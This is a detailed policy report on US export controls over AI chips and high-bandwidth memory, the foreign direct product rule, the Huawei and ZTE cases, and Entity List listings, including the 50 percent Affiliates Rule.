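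A consumer chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, such as the RTX 4090, still falls under 3A090.a, but the exporter can use the Notified Advanced Computing license exception. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) described this as a notification requirement for a small number of high-end gaming chips. Nvidia instead made the RTX 4090 D for China, with about a tenth of the processing units disabled. Its TPP is about 4,700, and cards below 4,800 need no notification.

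The "designed or marketed" test is weak because it depends on the maker's intentions, while the buyer decides where the card goes. Two chips with the same TPP and density can have different legal status because one company advertised its chip to gamers. A gaming card is a poor substitute for an H100 in a large training run, since its links to other chips are slow and it usually has much less memory, but a rack of them can be quite useful for running smaller models. BIS accepted that risk to avoid regulating a mass consumer market, and it asked for comments on how to draw the distinction more precisely.

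### What TPP misses

TPP is a reasonable measure of a chip's usefulness for training, where chips spend much of their time on multiplication. It is a much worse measure of how well a chip runs a finished language model, because the model produces its answer one fragment of a word (a "token") at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each token.

A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads memory at 4,000 GB/s, so it needs 17.5 milliseconds to read all the weights, which it must do for each token. The calculations for one token take about 140 billion operations, which the H20 could do in half a millisecond, so memory speed limits its output. For a single user, the H20 can generate at most about 57 tokens per second, compared with about 48 for the H100, which has slower memory. The H20 is therefore nearly 20% faster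 at this task, even though it has only 15% of the H100's TPP.

The H20's advantage shrinks when many people use the model at once, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. On the same figures, the H20's processor becomes the bottleneck at around 37 simultaneous users and the H100's at almost 300, so a busy service would get far more out of the H100. Long conversations make memory speed matter more again, since the chip also has to read a separate record of each user's text. Real systems add other delays, so these are upper limits, but they show why the H20 was a much better chip than its TPP suggested.

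BIS deliberately left memory out of its limits on chips. Its 2022 condition on links excluded traffic to and from "volatile memories", the kind a processor uses while working, and the 2023 formulas do not include memory either. A company could therefore have kept adding faster memory to an H20 without changing its classification. When BIS required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered other chips matching the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. In January 2026 BIS set ceilings on TPP and memory bandwidth for case-by-case review, but it did not add memory bandwidth to 3A090.a or .b.

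### The control on high-bandwidth memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first set a limit on memory speed in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule added paragraph 3A090.c, which covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately from a processor, and companies had to comply from December 31, 2024. BIS argued that advanced AI models and supercomputers need HBM's capacity and bandwidth.

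BIS controls memory by its bandwidth density, which is bandwidth in GB/s divided by the area of the stack or its package in square millimetres. The control applies above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. A third-generation stack (HBM3) moves about 819 GB/s from an area of roughly 120 square millimetres, a density of nearly 7. A memory chip on an RTX 4090 gaming card moves 84 GB/s from a package of 168 square millimetres, a density of 0.5. BIS can therefore control HBM without restricting the memory in gaming cards.

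Dividing a memory stack's bandwidth by its area makes sense because only a handful of stacks fit around the edge of a large processor die. The bandwidth each stack delivers from its small area therefore largely determines the bandwidth of the finished chip. Dividing by area also prevents a supplier from escaping the limit by selling smaller stacks.

The control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is aimed at Chinese chipmakers more than at Chinese buyers of American chips, because Nvidia's processors come with HBM already attached. Huawei can have processors made in China, but it also needs HBM, and three South Korean and American suppliers make 97% of HBM wafers, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. AI Frontiers described ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading maker of working memory, as still producing second-generation HBM. With so few suppliers, a limit on memory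 can hold back Chinese AI chips even when Chinese foundries can make the processors.

The licence requirement covers HBM going to Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, and to companies based there that receive it elsewhere. BIS presumes denial for most applications, but presumes approval for a company operating in China whose headquarters and ultimate parent are both outside D:5 and Macau. A European firm can therefore still expect a licence for its plant in China.

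Once a manufacturer has packaged HBM with a processor, the Bureau of Industry and Security classifies the combined product as a processor. It reasoned that the controls on the finished product are sufficient, but in January 2025 those controls did not require a licence for the H20. A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to buy HBM3 for its own chip, but not to buy the same kind of memory attached to an H20. This inconsistency lasted until the April 2025 letter.

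The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, written for packaging work, allows companies based in the United States or certain allied countries to ship HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. A typical second-generation stack qualifies at 2.8 (256 GB/s over 92 square millimetres), but HBM3 does not. This limit is close to what the Chinese memory maker CXMT could already make.

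The conditions require the designer of the finished chip to buy the memory directly and the supplier to send it straight to the packaging site, and distributors can't take part. The finished chip must generally stay below the limits in 3A090. If the packaging site is not American- or allied-owned, it must send the finished chips back to the exporter, who counts the HBM units inside because a missing stack could end up packaged with a controlled processor. A discrepancy of more than 1% stops further shipments until the exporter explains it, and an exporter who can't must report it to BIS within 60 days.

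### Fixed or moving limits

The figure of 4,800 has not changed since October 2022. In 2023 Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg cited press reports that BIS would update its chip rules at least once a year. BIS has issued many rules since, but the limits in 3A090.a and .b still date from October 2023. Morrison Foerster's list of the changes in November 2026 includes no changes to these limits.

A fixed limit is easier for companies to follow than one that changes. It also lets the American lead grow as new chips improve, which Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, wanted. Nvidia's A100 was 4% above the limit on total processing performance (TPP), while its newer B200 has 7.5 times the TPP the limit allows.

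The drawback is that the limit gradually reaches ordinary products. In 2022 only the best gaming card exceeded a TPP of 4,800. Its successor, the RTX 5090, has a TPP of about 6,700, and Nvidia again made a weaker version for China. Cheaper cards will also exceed the limit if progress continues. BIS wrote the data-centre note to prevent this problem at its lower limits, but the note doesn't cover chips at 4,800 or above. Desktop computers overtook the supercomputer limits of the 1990s in much the same way, though the exception for gaming chips makes the problem less urgent here.

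BIS could instead return to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected, tying the limit to the best American chip. In October 2022, the limit of 4,800 was about 30% of the H100's TPP. The same percentage of the B200's TPP would be about 10,900, which would put the A100 and RTX 4090 below the limit, but not the H100. Officials would not have to argue over each increase, but Nvidia's release schedule would determine when the controls loosened, even though an A100 would remain just as useful to a weapons laboratory.

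Tying the limit to the best chip China can produce avoids that problem, but the limit then depends heavily on how chips are measured. Outside estimates put the TPP of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which combines two processor dies, at about 12,000. A limit slightly above that would come close to allowing the H100, even if Huawei could make only a few 910Cs and their memory was slower. Moolenaar's proposal guards against this by also taking production volume, memory and links into account.

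Since January 2026 BIS has combined the two approaches. The fixed limits in 3A090 still determine which chips need a licence, but applications for chips below separate, much higher ceilings get case-by-case review. This is better than raising the 4,800 limit, because BIS still sees every order and can refuse it. It also means that a Chinese buyer or an American competitor can no longer tell from the published limit which chips BIS will allow.

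Changing the threshold would not have solved the problems with the A800 and the H20, because the 2022 test exempted any chip with slow enough links to other chips, however powerful it was, and the 2023 test ignored memory. In a regular review, officials would have to decide which properties matter for current AI systems before setting limits on them, and those properties can change quickly. Developers now use a much larger share of their computing power to run models than they did in 2022, which makes memory bandwidth more important than it was when BIS first set the threshold at 4,800.

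## Reaching goods made outside the United States

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and many then go to server factories elsewhere in Asia without passing through the United States. A control on shipments from American ports would not cover them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over such goods based on either the share of American parts in them or the American technology used to make them.

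### American parts: the de minimis rule

The de minimis rule covers a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. This threshold applies to most destinations, including China, but falls to 10% for a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea. Content counts only if it would need a licence to go to the same destination on its own. For example, if a German company builds a $40 million inspection machine for a Chinese factory with $12 million of American parts, and only $6 million of those parts would need a licence for China, the controlled share is 15% and the de minimis rule doesn't cover the machine.

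This rule works badly for chips. A processor from a Taiwanese foundry contains hardly any American parts, because the American contribution is the software that engineers used to design it and the machines that etched and inspected it. Manufacturers can also stay under the rule's threshold by changing suppliers.

For some goods, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has therefore cut the de minimis share to zero. In October 2023 it did so for certain lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, when a buyer wants them for advanced-node production and the exporting country does not control them itself. In December 2024 BIS added two more cases. One covers the most advanced chipmaking machines going to Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, and the other covers a wider range of chipmaking tools going to certain companies on the Entity List. In both, a single listed chip of US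 origin can bring a machine under American law, even if the chip is worth a few dollars and the machine is worth millions. The November 2026 control on data centres has no de minimis share either. Morrison Foerster explained that building a controlled American chip into a foreign machine does not exempt the chip from that rule.

### American technology: the foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule has several versions, each with a two-part test. The first part covers how the item was made, and the second covers where it is going or who will receive it. An item must meet both parts to be subject to the EAR under that version.

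An item meets the first part of the test if it is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, which BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines as the immediate product of using them. It also meets the first part if it comes from a factory that is itself such a product, or that has a "major component" that is. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one American etching machine on a production line is enough. Practically every advanced foundry uses machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so advanced chips from almost any foundry meet the first part of the test.

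The second part narrows the rule the most. The original version, from 1959, covers only goods on the national-security list going to a limited group of countries. Few people other than export-control lawyers paid attention to it until the United States tried to cut off Huawei.

### ZTE and the power of American parts

BIS first tried to cut off a large Chinese technology company in March 2016. It put ZTE, a maker of telecoms equipment and phones, on the Entity List for a scheme to sell Iran equipment with American parts, then suspended most of the restrictions within weeks while they negotiated. In March 2017 ZTE agreed to plead guilty and accept penalties of up to $1.19 billion, of which BIS suspended $300 million. BIS also suspended a seven-year denial order, which would bar ZTE from receiving anything subject to the EAR.

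ZTE had promised to discipline the employees responsible and told BIS it had, but it had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses. BIS activated the denial order in April 2018. ZTE depended on American suppliers, especially Qualcomm for phone processors, and within a month it announced that its main operations had stopped.

President Trump then wrote on Twitter that too many Chinese jobs were at stake and that he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business. In June, ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept BIS-chosen compliance monitors for ten years. BIS lifted the order in July. The Senate had voted to restore the ban in its defence bill, but Congress dropped the provision from the final version.

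The episode showed that Washington's existing authority over American goods was enough to halt a company with about 75,000 employees. It also gave every other Chinese technology company a reason to find suppliers outside the United States. Huawei, ZTE's much larger rival, had already done more than most to replace American suppliers, because its subsidiary HiSilicon designed processors for its phones and network equipment.

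### Huawei and the foundry gap

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List in May 2019, so suppliers needed a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR. Most of the chips that TSMC made for Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon were not subject to the EAR. Their American content was far below the 25% threshold, and the 1959 version of the foreign direct product rule did not cover them because ordinary phone processors were not on the national-security list. TSMC announced that it would keep supplying Huawei. Even Micron, an American memory maker, resumed some shipments that June after concluding that the products were outside the EAR.

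BIS took a year to respond. In May 2020 it wrote a version of the rule for Huawei alone, covering chips that foreign foundries made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, and had 120 days to deliver those already in production. But because the rule covered only chips made to Huawei's designs, Huawei could still buy standard phone processors designed by other companies, such as MediaTek of Taiwan.

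In August 2020 BIS removed that condition. The amended rule covers any item that meets the first part of the test if the supplier knows that a listed Huawei company is a party to the transaction, or that the item will go into something such a company makes, buys or orders. It still applies to Huawei.

Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, misread the foreign direct product rule. Its two competitors stopped selling to Huawei, while Seagate kept shipping drives from its Asian factories for about a year. Seagate had considered only the last stage of its manufacturing process, but BIS held that American equipment used at any stage could bring the drives under the rule. Seagate agreed in April 2023 to pay $300 million.

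The effect on Huawei was severe. The company accounted for about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but TSMC shipped it nothing after mid-September 2020. Huawei used stockpiled chips, sold its Honor phone brand, and bought 4G processors from Qualcomm under licences that did not cover 5G models. Its revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold Honor.

The cutoff was temporary. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC also uses American machines, so the rule applied to that chip just as it had to TSMC's. TSMC obeyed because it needed American tools and customers and good relations with Washington, but SMIC was already on the Entity List and had far less to lose. Huawei later also got TSMC-made dies for its AI chips through another TSMC customer.

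### The versions now in force

In October 2022 BIS used the same method for AI chips. That February it had gathered the scattered versions of the foreign direct product rule into one section of the EAR (BIS, 2022). Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* describes the Huawei rule as the model for a similar one covering Chinese companies involved in advanced computing. The Entity List uses a numbered footnote to mark the companies covered by each of these rules.

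The table shows the versions as of December 2026. Each also has its own list of the American technology and software that counts.

| Version | Foreign-made goods covered | Where they are going, or to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing | AI chips, computers containing them, related technology | Anywhere |
| Supercomputer | Any item | A supercomputer in, or going to, China or Macau |
| Chipmaking equipment | The most advanced machines | Macau or a D:5 country |
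| Footnote 1 | Any item | Listed Huawei companies |
| Footnote 4 | Any item | Listed Chinese supercomputing and AI-chip companies |
| Footnote 5 | A wider range of chipmaking equipment and parts | Listed companies that support advanced-node production |
| Footnote 3 | Any item | Listed military users tied to Russia and Belarus |
| Russia and Belarus | Nearly all listed items, and some unlisted ones | Russia, Belarus or occupied Crimea |
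| Iran | Electronics and most other listed technology | Iran or its government |
| National security | Items on the national-security list | China, Russia, embargoed countries and some others |
| Military | Military items under the EAR | Arms-embargoed and other restricted countries |
| Satellite | Spacecraft and related items | Arms-embargoed countries and a few others |

The advanced computing version covers a narrow range of goods but applies in a very wide range of places. The versions for Huawei and the footnote 4 companies can cover even a cheap power-management chip, but only if a named company is involved. The supercomputer version applies only if the exporter knows the goods are for a supercomputer, which the EAR define as a system that can do 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a large house. Roughly 1,500 H100s could reach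 that speed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the chipmaking-equipment and footnote 5 versions in December 2024, after it found that Chinese companies were still buying foreign machines that depended on American technology. Both versions broaden the first part of the test so that a machine meets it if it contains a chip made, packaged or tested with American-derived tools, even if the machine itself was designed and built without American technology. The bureau says exporters can presume that every chip qualifies, so in practice any modern chipmaking machine meets the first part unless the exporter can show otherwise.

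### A chip designed in Shanghai and made in Taiwan

Suppose a company in Shanghai that is not on any government list designs an AI chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 and hires a Taiwanese foundry to make it. The foundry's production line includes etching machines from Lam Research.

Those machines are essential to production and are direct products of American technology. The chip falls under 3A090.a because its TPP is above 4,800, so the advanced computing version covers it. That version now applies to any destination, so the chip is subject to the EAR as soon as the foundry makes it, even though no American company designed, made or bought it.

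The foundry needs a licence to ship the chip to Shanghai, and it should expect a refusal. The easier review policy of January 2026 would not help, because it makes a product's shipments to China depend on its American sales, and the Shanghai company has none. Sending the chips to the company's own data centre in Germany would also require a licence, because of the headquarters test.

The controls can apply to the design file before the foundry makes anything. The rule text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also covers technology that a company based in Macau or a D:5 country develops for producing a chip. If engineers in Shanghai used American software to design the chip, as they probably did, the file is itself a direct product, and the company may need a licence to send its own design to Taiwan.

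Now suppose the chip is much slower, with a TPP of 1,000. If the foundry makes it on an old 28-nanometre process, the advanced computing version doesn't apply and the foundry can ship it. If the foundry uses a newer process, the January 2025 presumption that the chip is controlled applies, and the foundry can overcome it only by one of a few approved routes, which BIS (2026) summarised in a notice. If the Shanghai company had a footnote 4 designation, the foundry would need a licence even for the 28-nanometre chip.

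The foundry has the records to work out whether a product is covered, but a company further down the supply chain may not. BIS offers a model certificate that suppliers can use to tell their customers. One company told BIS that the October 2022 rule affected tens of millions of separate items, each needing some analysis or marking. Another commenter expected even large foreign multinationals to "over-comply" by refusing legitimate sales.

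### Objections and the American reply

America's allies objected to US controls on foreign-made goods long before the controls on AI chips. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe by restricting equipment that European companies made under American licences. The European Community protested that this broke international law. Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts, and a Dutch court told an American-owned firm in the Netherlands to deliver its goods. Reagan withdrew the restrictions within five months.

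The legal argument has changed little since. States normally regulate what happens on their territory and what their own nationals do. A Taiwanese company that sells a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese buyer is outside both categories, and critics say that a machine or a piece of software does not keep its maker's nationality forever. International law also lets a state act against some foreign conduct that threatens its security, such as counterfeiting its currency. Lawyers disagree about how far that principle extends, and selling a phone processor is a much harder case. China calls the American rules "long-arm jurisdiction", and in December 2022 it challenged the chip controls at the World Trade Organization. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO to judge.

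The United States takes the legal position that its controls apply to the item rather than the person. Anyone may decline to use American tools, but those who use them accept the conditions. This argument is persuasive for a foundry that buys a Lam machine knowing the rules. It is weaker when a manufacturer's only link to the United States is a chip inside its product, made by a third company with tools the manufacturer has never seen. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended extending the controls to such products on practical grounds, arguing that a machine already restricted when it comes from the United States should not be freely available from abroad if it depends on American technology.

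Allied governments have mostly bargained over the rule instead of challenging it in court. In mid-2024 American officials reportedly threatened to use it against ASML and Tokyo Electron, the leading Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. The December 2024 versions largely exempted exports from the 33 countries named in BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024), which include the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. BIS said it exempted them because their governments belong to the international control regimes and have the authority to restrict the machines themselves. For the most advanced machines, exporters in any other country also need no licence if that country has equivalent controls. Neither exemption covers a Chinese company's subsidiary that ships from Japan.

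The exemptions put pressure on foreign governments to adopt similar controls, because otherwise American officials will decide which of their companies' sales can go ahead. BIS made a smaller concession to foreign toolmakers in its licensing policy for footnote 5 companies. It normally reviews an application case by case if a foreign product not subject to the license requirement could do the same job, since a refusal would then only send the sale to a competitor.

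China has copied the technique, and the United States is poorly placed to object to the principle. In October 2025 China announced that foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, or if their makers had used certain Chinese rare-earth technology. It suspended the measure the next month as part of a truce with the United States.

Until January 2025, the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule applied mainly to chips going to restricted countries or to Chinese-owned buyers. The AI diffusion rule extended it to the whole world. BIS rescinded most of the diffusion rule in November 2026 but kept that worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster. The worldwide licence requirement is gone, so a German company can buy a Taiwanese-made H200 without a licence. But the chip remains subject to the EAR in Germany,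 and a later resale or change of use can still require one.

The new controls depend on this wider scope. Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil were not among the restricted countries, so under the older scope BIS could not have required a licence for most Taiwanese-made chips going there. It also could not easily have regulated a foreign data centre that bought such chips for one purpose and later rented them to Chinese customers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warned that the Commerce Department might impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

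## Naming companies on the Entity List

Several of the foreign direct product rules apply only when a transaction involves a company whose Entity List entry has a numbered footnote. BIS first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about foreign buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction. In 2008 it widened the grounds for listing, and it now uses the list to restrict individual Chinese chip and AI companies without cutting off their whole industry.

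### How BIS lists a company

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the other members are the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and, in some cases, the Treasury. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency can propose a name, and the committee normally votes within 30 days, with a majority enough to add a company. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to more senior interagency bodies and finally to the President.

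The legal standard for listing a company is low. *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS can list a company that has never broken an export rule or handled American goods. It can also list a company because its government keeps blocking inspections, which the company may be unable to prevent.

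### What a listing forbids

Each entry lists the items that need a licence and how BIS will review applications. Many entries cover everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary office equipment. The requirement applies if the listed company is the buyer, the end user or an intermediary such as a freight forwarder. Licence exceptions are almost never available.

A listing is narrower than a full ban on business. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025), an American company may still buy from a listed firm, hire its former employees or join it in research that both sides are free to publish. A bank may transfer money to a listed firm if the payment has no connection to an illegal export.

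BIS can also list an address when several listed companies share it or when BIS does not know who is operating there. Exporters then need a licence to supply any company using that address. They may not rely on small differences in how an address is written, so "Suite 3, 4/F" matches "Room 03, 4th Floor" in the same building. In October 2025, BIS added 26 companies and people and three addresses, according to International Trade Insights.

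Companies often confuse the Entity List with the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. That list had 188 names after its June 2026 update, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*). It mainly affects Pentagon contracts, and a listing does not by itself require exporters to get a BIS licence.

### Getting off the list

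A listed company can ask the committee in writing, in English, to remove or change its entry. BIS first reviews the request, with no deadline, and the committee then has 30 days to vote. Removal requires a unanimous vote, so one agency can block it unless another takes the case to a higher level, where a majority decides. The restrictions stay in force until BIS publishes the removal, and the company can't appeal a refusal within BIS.

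The government can remove a company quickly when it wants to. In October 2025 BIS listed a Chinese subsidiary of Arrow Electronics, an American distributor of electronic parts, over components found in drones used by Iranian-backed groups. BIS took it off the list on November 10, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025). The agency had also recorded six Arrow names as aliases of an unrelated, similarly named Hong Kong company. It deleted the aliases but left the Hong Kong company on the list.

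### The main chip and AI listings

The table shows the most important listings after Huawei's in 2019.

| Effective date | Companies | BIS's main reason | Licence policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 18, 2020 | SMIC | Ties to China's military industry | Presumption of denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below; case by case for the rest |
| December 16, 2022 | YMTC, a maker of storage chips | Risk that it would pass American goods to listed companies such as Huawei | Presumption of denial |
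| December 16, 2022 | Cambricon, a designer of AI chips | Close ties to bodies that support the Chinese military | Presumption of denial, with footnote 4 |
| October 17, 2023 | Biren and Moore Threads, designers of graphics and AI chips | Developing advanced computing chips | Presumption of denial, with footnote 4 |
| December 2, 2024 | 140 toolmakers, chip factories, investment firms and others | Helping China make advanced chips for military use | Mostly presumption of denial, some with footnote 5 |
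| January 16, 2025 | Zhipu, a developer of AI models, and its subsidiaries | Advancing military modernisation through AI research | Presumption of denial |
| March 25, 2025 | Six subsidiaries of Inspur, a maker of servers | Helping develop supercomputers for military use | Presumption of denial |

The SMIC entry was the most lenient because BIS applied the presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" for advanced chips. Many chipmaking machines work for both older and newer processes, so SMIC could buy equipment for its older production lines that was also useful for making 7-nanometre chips.

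By 2022 BIS was listing Chinese companies for designing AI chips as well as for buying American goods. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities* described many of the companies added that December as major developers, makers and sellers of AI chips. Footnote 4 was so important because losing access to foreign foundries hurt these companies more than losing American parts. The December 2024 additions targeted Chinese suppliers that might replace foreign toolmakers. BIS did not add the memory maker CXMT, though the rule it published with the additions was partly meant to keep China from getting high-bandwidth memory.

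The March 2025 additions were among 82 entities, 53 of them in China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 82 More Entities*. In September BIS added another 32, including two Chinese firms that it accused of buying American chipmaking equipment for SMIC. It required a licence to supply any of the 32 with anything subject to the EAR, with a policy of denial or presumption of denial, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 32 More Entities*.

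BIS added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none between October 2025 and June 26, 2026, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) found no removals in the first half of 2026 either.

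### How companies get around a listing

Until September 2025, a listing did not cover a company's subsidiaries unless BIS also named them. BIS treated a separately incorporated subsidiary as "legally distinct", even if a listed parent owned all of it. A new company can be registered in days, while adding one to the list takes an investigation, a committee vote and a published rule.

BIS listed Inspur Group in March 2023 but did not list its main server business, a separate company, until March 2025. During those two years, American suppliers could treat that business as unlisted, while Chinese demand for AI servers was growing quickly.

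A listed company's executives can also start a new company under another name. BIS listed the supercomputer maker Sugon in June 2019, and some of Sugon's former executives soon founded Nettrix, which became one of China's largest makers of AI servers. BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025, more than five years after it was founded.

An unlisted company cannot legally act as a front for a listed one, and BIS can send exporters an "is informed" letter about a suspected front without first adding it to the Entity List. But exporters have to distinguish a front from a sister company with its own business. While the newer rule is suspended, BIS advises exporters to check that the buyer is a separate legal entity and that the goods won't end up with the listed company.

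A listing also restricts little if BIS grants the licences. In October 2021 Congress released figures showing that in about five months BIS had approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for suppliers to Huawei and 188 worth $42 billion for suppliers to SMIC. Actual sales were lower, because companies often ship less than a licence allows. Many approvals were consistent with the published policy, which left much of SMIC's trade to case-by-case review. BIS still describes a presumption of denial as the usual policy, but in *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) it reminded exporters that they "can always apply for a license".

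### The 50 percent rule

On September 29, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the "legally distinct" standard with one based on ownership. Its *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extends a listing to any foreign company in which listed companies together hold at least 50%, directly or through other companies. The rule applies the same 50% test to owners on BIS's separate list of military end users and to owners under certain Treasury sanctions.

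Suppose BIS has listed two companies, A and B. Company A needs a licence for everything subject to the EAR and faces a presumption of denial. Company B needs one only for items with their own entry on the control list, and BIS reviews its applications case by case.

| Ownership | Does the Affiliates Rule apply? |
|---|---|
| A holds 35% of C, and B holds 15% | Yes, on A's terms |
| A holds 15% of C, and B holds 35% | Yes, on A's terms |
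| C holds 50% of D | Yes, on A's terms |
| A holds 49% of E, and unlisted investors hold the rest | No, but the exporter must look more closely |
| A's unlisted parent holds 100% of F | No |

Company C is covered because A's and B's stakes in it add up to 50%. A's terms apply in both versions because BIS uses the strictest owner's terms, however small that owner's stake. Company D is covered because C is covered and C's whole 50% stake in D counts, even though A's and B's combined economic interest in D is only 25%.

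A listed owner's footnote passes down in the same way. If a listed Huawei company held 15% of a joint venture and another listed company held 35%, the foreign direct product rule for Huawei would apply to the joint venture. A foundry that had never sold to Huawei could then need a licence to supply the joint venture with an ordinary chip.

Companies E and F show the rule's limits. The rule applies only down the ownership chain, so it doesn't cover a listed firm's parent or sister companies. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* pointed out that it also doesn't cover companies that a listed firm controls but owns less than half of, though overlapping boards are a red flag. BIS would still have had to list Nettrix by name if its founders, rather than Sugon, held most of its shares.

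An affiliate can ask the committee to exclude it. BIS also issued a temporary licence of about two months for trade with affiliates in many allied countries and with some joint ventures. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and electronics, was one company that needed the licence. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was among the 140 names added in December 2024, so the new rule automatically extended Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia.

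### Comparison with the Treasury's rule

BIS took the 50% threshold from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers financial sanctions. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), a company is automatically sanctioned if sanctioned people or companies together own at least half of it. BIS reasoned that exporters already checked ownership for the Treasury and could extend the same checks to the Entity List.

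OFAC's sanctions restrict far more of a company's business than BIS's Entity List does. They freeze its property in the United States and stop Americans from dealing with it at all, while BIS restricts only goods, software and technology subject to the EAR. But BIS's restrictions apply even to a sale between two foreign companies with no American involved, if the goods are subject to the EAR.

BIS also adds together the stakes of owners on different lists. Suppose an Entity List company holds 40% of a business and someone under the relevant Treasury sanctions holds 10%. OFAC would not treat the business as sanctioned, because it would count only the 10% stake. Under the Affiliates Rule the stakes add up to 50%, and the export restrictions on the 10% owner could apply to the business if they were stricter than those on the 40% owner. *Understanding BIS’s Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications*,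 published on the legal analysis site JD Supra, identified this as a case where BIS goes further than the Treasury.

The rules also differ when an exporter can't determine a company's ownership. OFAC advises caution about large minority stakes. BIS requires an exporter that knows of a listed owner, but not the size of its stake, to determine the size or apply for a licence unless an exception is available. Liability is strict, so an exporter can break the rule without knowing about the listed owner, though BIS considers knowledge when it sets the penalty.

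### The suspension and the gap it leaves

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. BIS suspended it from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, and set it to return automatically a year later. Just before the suspension was due to end, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to January 10, 2027. As of December 2026, the old standard applies, and the Affiliates Rule's 50% standard will return in January unless BIS acts again.

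Even the old standard is unclear about foreign branches. In the Affiliates Rule, BIS wrote that a Chinese company's listing had not previously covered its sales office in Malaysia, unless BIS had listed the office too or the exporter had information that the goods were for the listed company. But in FAQs updated on the day the suspension began, BIS states that branches are part of a listed company and that the restrictions on the company apply wherever it is located. A cautious exporter would treat the Malaysian office as covered.

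The main argument against bringing back the Affiliates Rule is the cost of checking who owns each customer. Exporters can screen a customer's name against a public list in seconds, but no public list contains every company the rule covers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues “Affiliates Rule”* noted that many affiliates operate in places where ownership information is hard or impossible to obtain. A small supplier may turn away Chinese customers rather than pay for the research.

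BIS's estimate of the burden leaves out most of this work, because it does not count checking the owners of customers who turn out not to need a licence, who are probably the great majority. BIS expected 245 more licence applications and 35 more requests for exclusion each year. At its figures of 29.4 minutes per application and 15 hours per request, that comes to about 645 hours of paperwork a year for all exporters combined. The Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) recorded 29 public comments on the rule, but BIS did not consider them when it suspended the rule or when it extended the suspension.

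The gap is small for the best AI chips, because the headquarters test already covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It is wider for goods that BIS restricts mainly by naming the buyer, such as less advanced chipmaking equipment, spare parts and ordinary processors. The gap also weakens the footnotes. A listed AI-chip designer needs a licence to receive even a 28-nanometre chip from a Taiwanese foundry, but its separately incorporated subsidiary may not need one.

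Before the Affiliates Rule, BIS dealt with this gap by listing new subsidiaries as it found them. From October 2025 to at least late June 2026 it added none, so for most of that period exporters had neither an automatic rule nor an up-to-date list. BIS could reduce the gap and the cost of checking by publishing the names of affiliates it already knows about. When it issued the rule, it offered to consider such guidance, and it could start listing affiliates again without the rule.

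## Restricting chipmaking equipment and the people who service it

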